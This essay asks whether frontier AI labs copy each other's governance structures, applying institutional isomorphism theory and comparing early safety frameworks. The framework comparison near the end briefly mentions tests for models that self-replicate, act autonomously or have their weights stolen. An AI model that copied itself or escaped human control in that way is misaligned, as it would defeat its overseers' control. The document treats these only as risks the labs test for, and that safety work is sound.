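# Do governance structures spread between frontier AI labs through imitation?

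## What institutional isomorphism means and which structures are at issue

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To govern themselves, these companies have adopted statements of principle, policies on testing models for catastrophic risks, unusual boards, and legal forms that most corporations don't use. Some of these arrangements look very similar across labs, and one possible explanation is that the labs imitate one another.

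If frontier AI labs copy each other's governance structures, one lab's decision to adopt or drop a strict safety policy changes the whole industry, and a regulator or campaigner could influence every lab by persuading one. Otherwise, the decision changes only that lab, and anyone who wants the others to follow has to persuade each of them or get a law passed.

Two labs can end up with the same policy in several ways, so resemblance alone does not show that one imitated the other. Staff at one may have read the other's policy. A government may have asked both for it, or the same investors may have insisted on it. People may have brought the idea with them when they changed jobs. Or the two labs may have faced the same problem and independently reached the same solution. Sociologists have studied this kind of resemblance since the 1970s. They group many of the possible explanations under the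 term institutional isomorphism, the process by which organisations in one field grow alike for reasons other than efficiency.

### Why organisations in a field grow alike

Most of the vocabulary comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), an article by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. The title alludes to Max Weber, the German sociologist who warned that bureaucracy was such an effective means of control that no society could undo it once it was established. Weber thought the main cause of bureaucracy was market competition, since capitalist firms needed fast, exact and predictable administration. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that bureaucracy had become established but thought its main cause had moved "from the competitive marketplace to the state and the professions". They wanted to explain why so many organisations are the same, whereas many theorists of the time were asking why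 organisations differ so much.

"The Iron Cage Revisited", DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 paper on institutional isomorphism, studies the organisational field, meaning all the organisations that together make up a recognised area of institutional life. A field includes the firms that make similar products and their main suppliers, customers and regulators. For frontier AI, that would include the labs, the chip makers and cloud companies that supply them, the businesses that buy their models, and the government bodies that test or regulate those models.

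An industry can exist for some time before it becomes a field in this sense. DiMaggio and Powell list four signs that a field is forming: the organisations deal with each other more; some come to dominate and stable coalitions appear; each must handle more information; and the people in them realise they are part of a common enterprise.

The definition is wide because two organisations can grow alike without any contact. DiMaggio and Powell distinguish connectedness, which means dealings such as contracts, shared memberships or staff who change employers, from structural equivalence, which means having the same kinds of ties to the same third parties. Two labs with the same investors and the same regulator would be structurally equivalent even if nobody at either had read the other's policies.

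Once a field has formed, its organisations tend to become more alike. The first to adopt a new practice usually want better results. As the practice spreads, it takes on a meaning beyond its technical use, and past some threshold organisations adopt it mainly because it makes them look legitimate. Studies of American city government found roughly this pattern. Managers keep trying to improve their own organisations, and each decision may be rational on its own, but together their decisions reduce the variety among organisations.

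### The three mechanisms

DiMaggio and Powell name three sources of this pressure.

Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organisation depends on and from the expectations of the society around it. The clearest example is law, such as the environmental law that requires manufacturers to fit pollution controls. But organisations can also face coercive pressure without being ordered to change. DiMaggio and Powell also cite neighbourhood associations, many of them committed to participatory democracy, that developed hierarchies to win support from more hierarchical donor organisations.

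Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When an organisation's leaders don't understand its technology well or can't agree on its purpose, copying another organisation that seems successful is an easy way to find a workable answer. In the late nineteenth century, the Japanese government sent officials abroad to study the French courts, army and police, the British navy and postal system, and American banks, and modelled its own reforms on what they saw. The organisation being copied may not know about it or want it.

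Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who trained at the same universities and belong to the same associations tend to see the same problems and approve of the same solutions, and they take these views with them when they change employers. One study of school superintendents in Wisconsin found them so similar in background and outlook that their further career advancement was close to random.

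DiMaggio and Powell concede that observers can't always tell the three mechanisms apart, as one of their own cases shows. On the advice of a large consulting firm, a public television station reorganised itself into divisions. Its managers expected the new structure to impress corporate sponsors but doubted that it was more efficient, and some divisions ended up duplicating each other's work. The station was WNET in New York, and Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, adds that it had lost government money in the Reagan-era budget cuts and did not want to upset its critics in Washington. So there was coercion from funders, imitation of other broadcasters, and a profession of consultants who took the same few models from client to client. Someone who saw only the new organisation chart could not have said which of these produced it.

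Staff moves are particularly hard to classify, because DiMaggio and Powell treat them both as a way for organisational models to spread unintentionally and as a channel for professional norms. If a researcher leaves one lab for another and helps write a similar policy there, the move could be evidence for either mechanism.

### How this differs from market competition

Competition also makes organisations alike. In an open market, firms with unsuitable forms fail or adjust, and the survivors resemble each other because they share a form that works. DiMaggio and Powell call this competitive isomorphism and distinguish it from institutional isomorphism, in which organisations seek legitimacy and political standing as well as customers.

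Forty years later, Powell (2023) summarised the theory in 75 words, starting with market competition, in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Where competition is fierce and selection by performance is intense, organisations in the same niche will become similar anyway. Where competition or selection is weaker, the institutional mechanisms matter, but only in a well-structured field that also has at least one of a common source of regulation, success that is ambiguous or hard to predict, or active professions.

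Institutional isomorphism may still occur among frontier labs despite their intense competition. They compete over models, customers and researchers, and it is not clear that many customers choose a model because of its developer's charter or board. Competition may therefore select strongly among products but only weakly among governance structures. The likely exception is a rule that costs money, such as a promise to hold back a release. If several labs drop such a rule because it loses them business, competition has made them alike, even if they all drop it in the same month and appear to be imitating each other.

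### What the theory predicts for AI labs

DiMaggio and Powell drew twelve hypotheses from their argument, six about individual organisations and six about whole fields, and left others to test them. Several of these hypotheses fit frontier AI labs closely.

The less an organisation knows about how to achieve its goals, the more it will model itself on others that its leaders think successful. Ambiguous goals have the same effect, because an organisation whose purpose is disputed depends heavily on appearances for its legitimacy, and because copying spares its members a painful argument about what they are trying to do. Both conditions hold in frontier AI. OpenAI's *Charter* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and nobody can measure progress towards that goal. As for the means, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*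 (2025), a comparison of companies' policies on catastrophic risk, notes that setting risk tolerances and measuring risks against them may require methods that do not yet exist.

DiMaggio and Powell expect a jump in uncertainty to bring a field a short period of ideologically driven experiment, then rapid convergence. Newcomers could add variety, but they imitate established practice to make up for being new. DiMaggio and Powell also expect a field to converge faster when it has few visible organizational models to copy.

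Other hypotheses are that the more an organisation depends on another, and the fewer alternatives it has, the more it will come to resemble it, and that a field should be more uniform if it draws its vital resources from one source or a few similar ones. Frontier training is so expensive that only a small number of investors and cloud companies can pay for it or supply the computers, so both hypotheses seem to fit the labs. But these hypotheses are about conformity to funders, and would apply even if no lab ever looked at a rival.

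The theory's weakness as a guide to the labs is that nearly every hypothesis predicts more similarity, so a finding that the labs have grown alike would hardly help to tell the hypotheses apart. DiMaggio and Powell suggest measuring isomorphism as a fall in variation over time. They also warn that organisations can be very similar on one dimension and very different on another, which is a reason to examine charters, boards and other structures separately. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that many researchers came to treat isomorphism as a cause of the spread of practices, although the original idea was that it is a possible result.

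In his lecture, Powell listed what he and DiMaggio would say if they had to review their article today. They would complain that coercive isomorphism sounds like resource dependence, an existing theory about how organisations depend on those who control what they need. They would ask how established practices get dropped, and what happens when the mechanisms push organisations in different directions. They would also add mechanisms, including proselytising, in which an organisation champions its own model. The gap about dropping practices is serious here, because a theory of how labs adopt a commitment does not automatically explain how they abandon it. Proselytising matters because publishing a policy in the hope that rivals will adopt it is different from having rivals copy it unasked.

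### Decoupling

A lab can also adopt a structure without changing how it works. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure, which includes its offices, programmes, goals and policies, from its day-to-day work. They argue that many parts of the formal structure exist because society has come to regard them as proper. A No Smoking sign helps a firm avoid charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Economic forecasts can reassure a company's investors even if nobody reads them.

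Structures of this sort often get in the way of the work. Checking closely whether daily activity matched the formal structure would only create a public record of the mismatch, so managers tend not to do it. They leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and make inspection ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of formal structure from day-to-day practice "decoupling". They conclude that organisations in one industry will tend to have similar formal structures but may differ a great deal in practice. They don't regard decoupling as fraud, since the people involved may well act in good faith and work hard, informally, to make things come out right.

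Decoupling is easiest where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which any customer can inspect, with schooling, which is much harder to discredit. Protection against catastrophe is closer to schooling, because outsiders can't tell a lab that prevented a disaster from one that was never going to have one.

Unlike Meyer and Rowan, DiMaggio and Powell expect substantial internal change to accompany ceremonial change. They also cite research finding that staff hired to satisfy an outside requirement defend their function, which can shift power inside the organisation in the long run. On that view, a safety team that a lab set up mostly for show could gain real influence. Published documents can't settle which of the two predictions is right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes a warning that commitments on paper may not reflect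 internal practice. A company with fewer public commitments may even have stronger internal governance.

### The four structures

The four kinds of structure at issue are all visible from outside, at least in outline. DiMaggio and Powell thought structural models get some of their power from this visibility, because changes in policy and strategy are harder to notice.

A charter is a public statement of the principles a lab says it will follow in pursuing its mission. OpenAI's charter dates from 2018. In the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI left that promise out of the new principles it issued in April 2026, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's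 changing* (2026).

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will test models for catastrophic risks and respond to the results. The usual example is Anthropic's, first published in 2023. Policies that share this label differ considerably in content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores Anthropic's framework at 49% on governance, OpenAI's at 35%, Microsoft's at 25% and Amazon's at 21%.

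Board design means the rules for who sits on a lab's board and who appoints its members. The board can overrule or dismiss the lab's executives. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members hold no shares in the company, can choose directors.

Ownership form is a company's legal type, which determines what its directors owe to shareholders and others. In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. A rival could copy a charter quickly, but copying an ownership form would require lawyers, the consent of its shareholders and sometimes that of a public official.

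## How researchers tell copying from other causes of similarity

Researchers have tested ideas about institutional isomorphism mostly on cities, large corporations and broadcasters. These studies give some idea of what copying looks like when there are hundreds of organisations to compare. They also show how often apparent copying has another plausible explanation.

### Early and late adopters

In the classic study, *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, Tolbert and Zucker (1983) traced the spread of civil service reform through 167 American cities. Before the reform, a mayor could give city jobs to supporters. Reformed cities hired by examination and protected their staff from being fired for political reasons. Some states required their cities to adopt the reform and others let them choose, so Tolbert and Zucker could compare the two groups from 1880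 to 1935.

The reform spread quickly in states that required it but took decades elsewhere. In those other states, a city's characteristics, such as the share of immigrants in its population, helped predict adoption at first but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were solving a problem of their own, while late adopters took up the reform because it had become the proper way to run a city.

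The second half of that conclusion rests on the lack of a correlation between cities' measured characteristics and their decisions. The cities may have been seeking legitimacy, or the researchers may have measured the wrong characteristics. *Civil Service Adoption in America*, a later study of more than 1,000 municipal governments, points to the political influence of city employees, which earlier scholars had largely ignored. Employees stood to gain from job protection, and they pushed for the reform where they had enough influence. A wave of adoptions could therefore come partly from similar campaigns in many separate cities. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also cite work by Kennedy and Fiss, who found that both early and late adopters expected to gain efficiency and legitimacy. So a late adoption date is weak evidence that a lab was seeking only legitimacy.

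### Two practices, two routes

During the 1980s, corporate raiders bought many large American companies against the wishes of their managers. Two defences became common. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a raider acquires a large stake, which makes the takeover much more expensive. A golden parachute is a contract that pays executives a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

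Davis and Greve (1997), in *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s*, studied how two takeover defences, poison pills and golden parachutes, spread among Fortune 500 companies. They recorded when each company adopted each defence, which companies shared a director, and which were headquartered in the same metropolitan area. Poison pills spread quickly, and a company was more likely to adopt one if it shared directors with companies that already had one. Golden parachutes spread slowly, and adoption depended on whether other companies in the same area had them.

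The two defences spread by different routes among the same companies, which faced the same raiders in the same decade, so a general rise in the threat of takeover can't easily explain the difference. The study is therefore better evidence of influence than a count of adopters would be. It also gives another reason to examine the labs' safety frameworks and board designs separately, since each could spread by its own route.

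According to *Nothing but Net* (2015), an account of research on board networks, firms were more likely to imitate a company's golden parachutes if that company shared directors with many others. Having many shared directors had little relation to corporate performance, so the most imitated companies weren't necessarily the best run.

Chu and Davis (2016) found that ties to earlier adopters through shared directors no longer explain how practices spread among large American companies. They wrote that any new practices that still spread quickly do so by some other mechanism. Evidence that corporations influenced each other through their boards in the 1980s therefore doesn't show that labs do so now.

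### Policies that companies adopted and didn't carry out

All of these studies count an organisation as an adopter once it has the policy. The management scholars Westphal and Zajac studied what happened after adoption.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) is about share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares and so returns cash to investors. Investors at the time suspected managers of hoarding cash, and share prices usually rose when a company announced a buyback plan. The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. But a plan sets how many shares the company may buy without setting a schedule, so a company could announce one and then buy very little.

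Westphal and Zajac found that companies bought an average of 9% of the shares still available under their plans each year. They first estimated which companies would adopt a plan, so that differences between adopters and other companies would not distort the results, and then how far the adopters carried it out. Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because most directors had joined after the chief executive took office.

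They also bought less if they shared directors with companies that had announced buybacks and not followed through. The model implies that a company whose connections had bought nothing would purchase about 2 percentage points less of its allowance each year than one whose connections had bought their full allowance. The effect also crossed from one policy to another. Many companies had adopted long-term incentive plans, meant to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests, but 54% of those plans had never granted any shares. Companies that shared directors with firms whose incentive plans had gone unused were less likely to carry out their buybacks.

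One organisation may learn from another that announcing a reform is enough, even without carrying it out. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, Westphal and Zajac found that share prices could rise when a company adopted an incentive plan, even if it never used the plan. Adopting a plan for show also made other, more substantive reforms less likely.

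More recent evidence on buybacks is more favourable to companies. David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, said in *Study: Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* (2009) that some companies announce buybacks they never mean to make, but that this is rare. A company may also stop buying for good reasons, such as a rise in its share price, so an unfinished plan isn't proof of bad faith. Disclosure also seems to encourage companies to finish their buybacks. From January 2004, the American securities regulator required companies to report their actual purchases every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007), which tracked 365 programmes announced in 2004, found that companies had become more likely to complete them.

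The pattern also appears after the 1980s. In *All The Rage*, Van Bekkum and Zhang (2014) examined rules that require executives to own a minimum amount of their company's shares. By 2010, about two-thirds of the companies in the S&P 1500 had such rules. Board connections strongly explained which companies adopted them, but the companies applied them very loosely, and their managers owned no more shares than before.

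### How organisations drop a practice

Powell's complaint that the theory has little to say about abandonment is a fair one, but two studies do address it.

Greve (1995), in *Jumping Ship*, studied American radio stations that gave up the Easy Listening format between 1984 and 1993. Stations might have dropped it because rivals were taking their listeners, or because they saw other stations dropping it and took that as a clue about the format's future. Greve tested both explanations and found support for the second. Stations paid most attention to those they could easily observe, including stations with the same corporate owner in other cities. This is useful evidence because stations in different cities don't compete for the same listeners. However, a common owner might have ordered the change, which would be closer to coercion than to imitation. And if Easy Listening was losing its audience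 everywhere, stations would have left it in quick succession even without imitating each other.

The second study is closer to the situation of an AI lab that wants to withdraw a public promise. Large Japanese companies had long assured their regular employees of a job until retirement. After the stock market collapse and recession of the early 1990s, many managers thought they could no longer afford this. In *Safety in Numbers*, Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001) followed listed companies from 1990 to 1997 to see which cut staff first.

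The working version of their paper covers 1,638 companies in 18 industries and counts a fall of 5% or more in a company's workforce in one year as downsizing. The share of companies that downsized rose from 5.9% in 1990 to 24% in 1997. Poor sales and profits started the downsizing, but large, old and prestigious companies held back even when they were losing money, and so did companies that paid high wages. Companies with more foreign shareholders were quicker to cut. As downsizing spread, size, age and prestige made less difference.

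Ahmadjian and Robinson explain this as safety in numbers. When the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees in 1993 to choose between retirement and dismissal, the press treated it as a sign that permanent employment was ending, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements attracted little notice. Each new case made the public less likely to single out the next one, so companies may have followed their rivals without being persuaded that those rivals were right.

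Large companies may have waited longer to cut jobs because they had more money. Ahmadjian and Robinson controlled for the number of years in which each company had lost money, and the result held. It was much weaker for cuts of 10% or more, perhaps because a cut of that size still stood out. Their measure also includes hiring freezes, early retirement and transfers to affiliated firms, so a company could shrink its workforce by 5% without dismissing anyone to whom it had promised a job. This leaves some doubt about how far companies abandoned lifetime employment, and *Race to the Bottom?*, an essay on Japanese multinationals, argues that the system was still intact.

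Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study of controversial practices by Briscoe and Safford, who found that a former opponent's change of mind triggered wider adoption because it showed others that the practice was no longer very controversial. By the same logic, if a promise is going out of favour, rivals might learn more from its strongest supporter dropping it than from an earlier exit by a company that never much liked it. Briscoe and Safford studied adoption, so applying their finding to abandonment is an extrapolation.

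### Why researchers see imitation so often

In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mizruchi and Fein examined how other scholars had used DiMaggio and Powell's article. They found 26 articles that tried to measure and test its mechanisms, but only two covered all three. Most researchers concentrated on mimetic pressure and neglected coercive and normative pressure. Mizruchi and Fein also argued that some findings published as evidence of imitation could just as well have had other causes. A firm that adopts what its largest competitors have adopted may be copying them, or the same lenders and customers may have made the same demand of all of them.

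Their explanation was partly academic fashion, since North American social scientists had lost interest in power. Boxenbaum and Jonsson suggest a more practical reason, that imitation is easier to study with statistics. A researcher can use a list of adoption dates to show that one firm followed another, but to show that a funder applied pressure in private, they have to find out what the funder said. Researchers who study AI labs face the same temptation to focus on imitation, because the labs' policies are public and dated while their dealings with investors and officials mostly aren't.

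One remedy is to study the imitating organization from the inside, though few outsiders get that access. Still and Strang did this at a leading bank that had a formal practice of comparing itself with other firms. They found that the bank tended to borrow from prestigious firms and from those where its own executives used to work.

### Why dates and resemblance don't settle the question

Better data would only partly remove the difficulty. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the economist Charles Manski showed that in some conditions no amount of data on how a group behaves can reveal whether its members influence each other. He called this the reflection problem, because an observer who knew nothing about optics and saw a person and their mirror image move together could not tell which was causing the other to move.

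A simplified version shows why. Suppose the strictness of a lab's safety policy, *y*, depends on the average strictness across all labs, *m*, and on public pressure, *x*, which every lab feels equally:

*y* = *b* × *m* + *c* × *x* + *e*

Here *b* is the strength of copying, *c* is the direct effect of public pressure, and *e* covers factors specific to that lab. These factors average to zero across the field, so *m* = *c* × *x* / (1 − *b*).

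If labs copy each other a good deal, with *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the average policy has a strictness of 2*x*, and each lab's policy is 2*x* + *e*. If labs ignore each other, so *b* = 0, but public pressure has twice the direct effect, with *c* = 2, both results are the same. The two cases therefore produce identical records, but persuading one lab to be stricter would change the others' policies only in the first case.

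Dates can help researchers identify copying if one lab's policy affects the others after a delay. But researchers have to know roughly how long the delay is, and nobody knows how long a lab takes to read a rival's policy, argue about it and write its own.

Researchers can tell copying from other causes more easily when they find something that affects some organisations and not others. Sweeting, an economist, studied whether radio stations deliberately play commercials at the same time, so that listeners who switch stations only find more commercials. Stations might also do this by accident, because they all plan their hours in a similar way. Radio markets are local, so Sweeting could compare cities. If stations are coordinating, their commercials should overlap more in cities with fewer stations and in cities where people listen less to stations from nearby markets. Researchers have no similar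 set of separate markets to compare in frontier AI, because the leading labs all belong to one field and most of them operate under much the same pressures.

Shalizi and Thomas (2011) argue in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observational data generally cannot separate influence between friends from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. They use the question parents ask their children, whether they would jump off a bridge if a friend did. If two friends both jump, they may have influenced each other, they may have become friends because they both like taking risks, or the bridge may have been collapsing.

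If the similarity that led two people or organisations to form a tie also affects their behaviour, and the researcher hasn't measured it, then influence and similarity can produce the same pattern in the data. Shalizi and Thomas showed that this can happen even when influence seems to run in only one direction, which other researchers had taken as a sign of real contagion. The problem is acute among AI labs because people who worry about catastrophic risk tend to know each other and to have worked together. Two labs with close personal ties might therefore write similar policies even if neither had seen the other's.

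### Three firms and one rule

In a hypothetical case, three firms adopt a rule that an outside expert must review every new product before release. Alder adopts it in January, Birch in May and Cedar in August.

One explanation is that Alder invented the rule. In this account, Birch's managers read about it in January and needed four months to write their own version. Cedar's managers waited to see whether it would last, and adopted the rule three months after Birch.

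Another possible explanation is that a government minister wrote to all three firms in December and asked them to introduce outside review. Alder is small and needed one month. Birch took five because it had to consult its investors, and Cedar took eight because it has a large legal department and several subsidiaries.

| Firm | Adopts the rule | If the later firms copied | If all three answered the minister |
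|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | January | Invented the rule | 1 month after the letter |
| Birch | May | 4 months after Alder | 5 months after the letter |
| Cedar | August | 3 months after Birch | 8 months after the letter |

Both accounts fit the dates, so no statistical analysis of the dates could favour either. Both might also be partly true, if all three firms wanted a rule because of the minister's letter and the other two learned what one looked like from Alder's text. Only other evidence could help, such as a draft from Birch dated before January, or the behaviour of a fourth firm that never received the letter.

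A real field of about a dozen labs is only slightly better than three firms. Suppose six labs have close ties to the first adopter and six don't, and that five of the first six adopt a policy compared with two of the others. If ties made no difference and seven of the twelve labs adopted at random, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about one time in eight. Westphal and Zajac had 2,652 yearly observations of companies. Even before it allowed for differences between industries, their basic model used sixteen explanatory variables, which is more than the number of frontier labs. Researchers can't study frontier labs statistically the way they studied American corporations, so the case for or against copying has to come from detailed evidence about individual labs.

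### Five tests

The order of adoption is the easiest thing to check. If a lab finished its policy before its supposed source published one, it can't have copied the published text, although its staff might have heard about a draft. The order is much stronger evidence against copying than for it, because one lab has to be first even if none copies another. If three labs act independently at random times, each will be first a third of the time.

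Shared wording is stronger evidence of contact than similar rules. Two labs that face the same risk may well write similar rules independently, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual term, settle on the same arbitrary number of levels or make the same mistake. The main alternative explanation is a shared template, since both labs may have copied wording from a government, a consultant or a standards body without looking at each other. Matching text is also evidence only about the documents, not about what the labs do, as the history of buyback plans shows.

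A comparison also needs to include labs that could have adopted a structure and didn't. Finding that every adopter had seen the structure at another lab isn't evidence of copying if the non-adopters had seen it too. Tolbert and Zucker could separate the effect of law from other influences because their data included cities with no legal requirement. The equivalent here would be a lab that knew of a rival's policy but faced no government request or investor demand for one. If such labs usually adopt the policy anyway, copying becomes a more likely explanation. Otherwise, government or investor pressure probably led the other labs to adopt it. Labs in different countries may allow a similar comparison, though they differ in many other ways.

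The reasons labs give for their decisions deserve some weight, particularly when they are specific, date from before the decision, or are slightly embarrassing. A company's admission that it took an idea from a competitor is fairly credible because the company gains little by making it, whereas it has an obvious interest in claiming that it followed its own principles or inspired everyone else. Internal documents and sworn testimony are better evidence than blog posts. Even honest people can be wrong about why their organisation did something, especially when many people had to agree on the decision.

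The last test is whether a firm changes its rule when the firm it may have copied does. If Birch adopted outside review only because Alder had it, Birch's managers have less reason to keep the rule once Alder drops it. If they adopted it because of the minister, they should keep it for as long as the minister cares. The same reasoning applies when Alder makes its rule stricter. But a firm may keep a copied rule for its own reasons, perhaps because the staff it hired to run the reviews now defend them. Several firms may also drop a rule together because it has become too expensive for all of them. The test is therefore most useful when the copied firm changes its rule for a reason specific to it, such as a lawsuit or a new chief executive, because its rivals then have no separate reason to change at the same time.

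## The case for copying: how safety frameworks multiplied after 2023

Of the four structures, safety frameworks look the most likely to have been copied. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to publish a policy on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. By March 2025 twelve companies had published something similar. Anthropic had hoped for this and claims some of the credit.

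### The race to the top

In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and explained its aims for the first (Anthropic, 2026). One aim was to put pressure on Anthropic itself by making safeguards a condition of training and releasing new models. Another was to "encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies". Anthropic calls this a race to the top, because companies would have a reason to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Over time, such policies might become voluntary industry standards or shape AI laws.

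Anthropic had already stated this aim in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it said that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies and that this had motivated it to publish its own. Powell calls this proselytising.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create a testbed for regulation, since governments could more easily require a safeguard that many large developers had already adopted or agreed was important. He hoped these voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

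Karnofsky used to think that companies would compete over the text of their policies and that better text would make them behave better. He now gives more weight to what happens inside companies whose employees believe in the policy and act in its spirit.

Anthropic's verdict on the original theory is mixed. It concedes that its capability thresholds produced less agreement about risk than it had hoped, and that governments have moved slowly. But it counts the race to the top as a success, saying that "within a few months" OpenAI and Google DeepMind "adopted broadly similar frameworks". Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, go further in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They say many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and count eleven companies that have adopted a framework since.

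Neither statement is strong evidence by itself. Anthropic benefits from being seen as the company that raised everyone's standards. Williams and Freund have less to gain, but they make the point in a single sentence before warning that other companies may now weaken their policies too. They don't compare the text of the policies.

The theory also allows for two kinds of influence. A rival might adopt a framework because its leaders weren't sure how to handle dangerous models and Anthropic had offered an answer, which DiMaggio and Powell would call mimetic pressure. Or it might already know what it wanted to do and publish a framework only to avoid looking careless. Anthropic's decision changes what the rival does in both cases, so the difference may not matter much to a campaigner who wants to move the whole industry. But it affects whether the policy lasts, since a company that published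 only for appearances has little reason to keep its policy once others weaken theirs.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, ARC Evals (now METR) published a post on the general form of such policies and disclosed that it had helped write Anthropic's, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

On 26 October 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on catastrophic risks and promised a policy to go with it. It published a beta version of that policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's policy, which fits Anthropic's phrase "within a few months", but Google DeepMind's came after eight months, which is rather long for "a few".

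The best record of what followed is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which METR has updated several times. The first edition, in August 2024, covered those three companies. The March 2025 edition covered twelve, adding Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Cohere's framework and xAI's draft both date from February 2025. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but METR left them off the list. The December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies.

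Safety frameworks spread slowly at first and then quickly. This pattern would fit either companies adopting them because they had become the proper thing for an AI company to have, or companies keeping a promise to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks.

METR looks for nine elements in each policy: capability thresholds, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), safeguards on release, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, testing that brings out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and a procedure for updates. In its December 2025 table, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four.

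METR took its nine elements from what the first three policies had in common, so those three were bound to score nine. For the other companies, the table measures how closely their policies resemble the first three. It would miss any feature that only the later frameworks share, and it counts a vague promise the same as a firm one.

DiMaggio and Powell suggested measuring isomorphism as a fall in variation over time, and the two 2025 editions allow a rough version of this. Nine elements and nine later companies give 81 possible entries, of which METR found 57 in March and 62 in December. Cohere gained one, Nvidia two and Meta one, while xAI gained two and lost one. The later companies therefore moved slightly closer to the first three over nine months, though part of the change may come from METR reading the same text differently. By December, METR was also quoting European guidance and a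 Californian law that call for several of these elements, so the companies had reasons to converge other than copying each other.

### The first three frameworks compared

Counting elements can't show how similar two policies are in detail. The first versions are the most useful to compare because the companies wrote them before most of the later laws and promises existed.

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It based these loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so Anthropic was borrowing too, though from another field. It placed its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human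 help.

The other two documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The table uses "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks; autonomy and self-replication | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research |
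| Levels | AI Safety Levels 1 to 5 and above, one for the whole model, with the higher ones left for later | Low, medium, high and critical, for each risk area | Seven Critical Capability Levels, one or two for each risk area |
| Testing | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold rise in effective compute, or after a major breakthrough | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
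| What triggers safeguards | Test results that suggest the next level is near | A high or critical score, or a forecast of one | Passing an "early warning" test |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium risk and no further development above high risk | Put release or development on hold, or add other protocols |
| Who decides | The board approves changes to the policy; a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not specified |

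All three companies use the same basic logic. They name dangerous abilities in advance, test for them, and require stronger safeguards before going further if a model has one. Their frameworks all cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. They also treat protecting a model from theft separately from controlling what its users can do with it.

That last distinction is the best evidence that OpenAI worked from Anthropic's wording, or that both companies drew on the same text. Anthropic defined containment risks as risks from "merely possessing" a powerful model, and deployment risks as risks from its "active use". Three months later OpenAI wrote that containment measures reduce risks "related to possession of a frontier model" and that deployment mitigations reduce risks "from active use". Two companies could easily arrive at the same distinction independently,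 but they are much less likely to both choose the word "containment" for protection against theft, pair it with "deployment", and define the pair in nearly the same terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI also define catastrophe in similar terms. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023, OpenAI used the same dollar figure but referred only to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* changed this to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, which is closer to Anthropic's definition. A threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is fairly arbitrary, so the match suggests a shared source.

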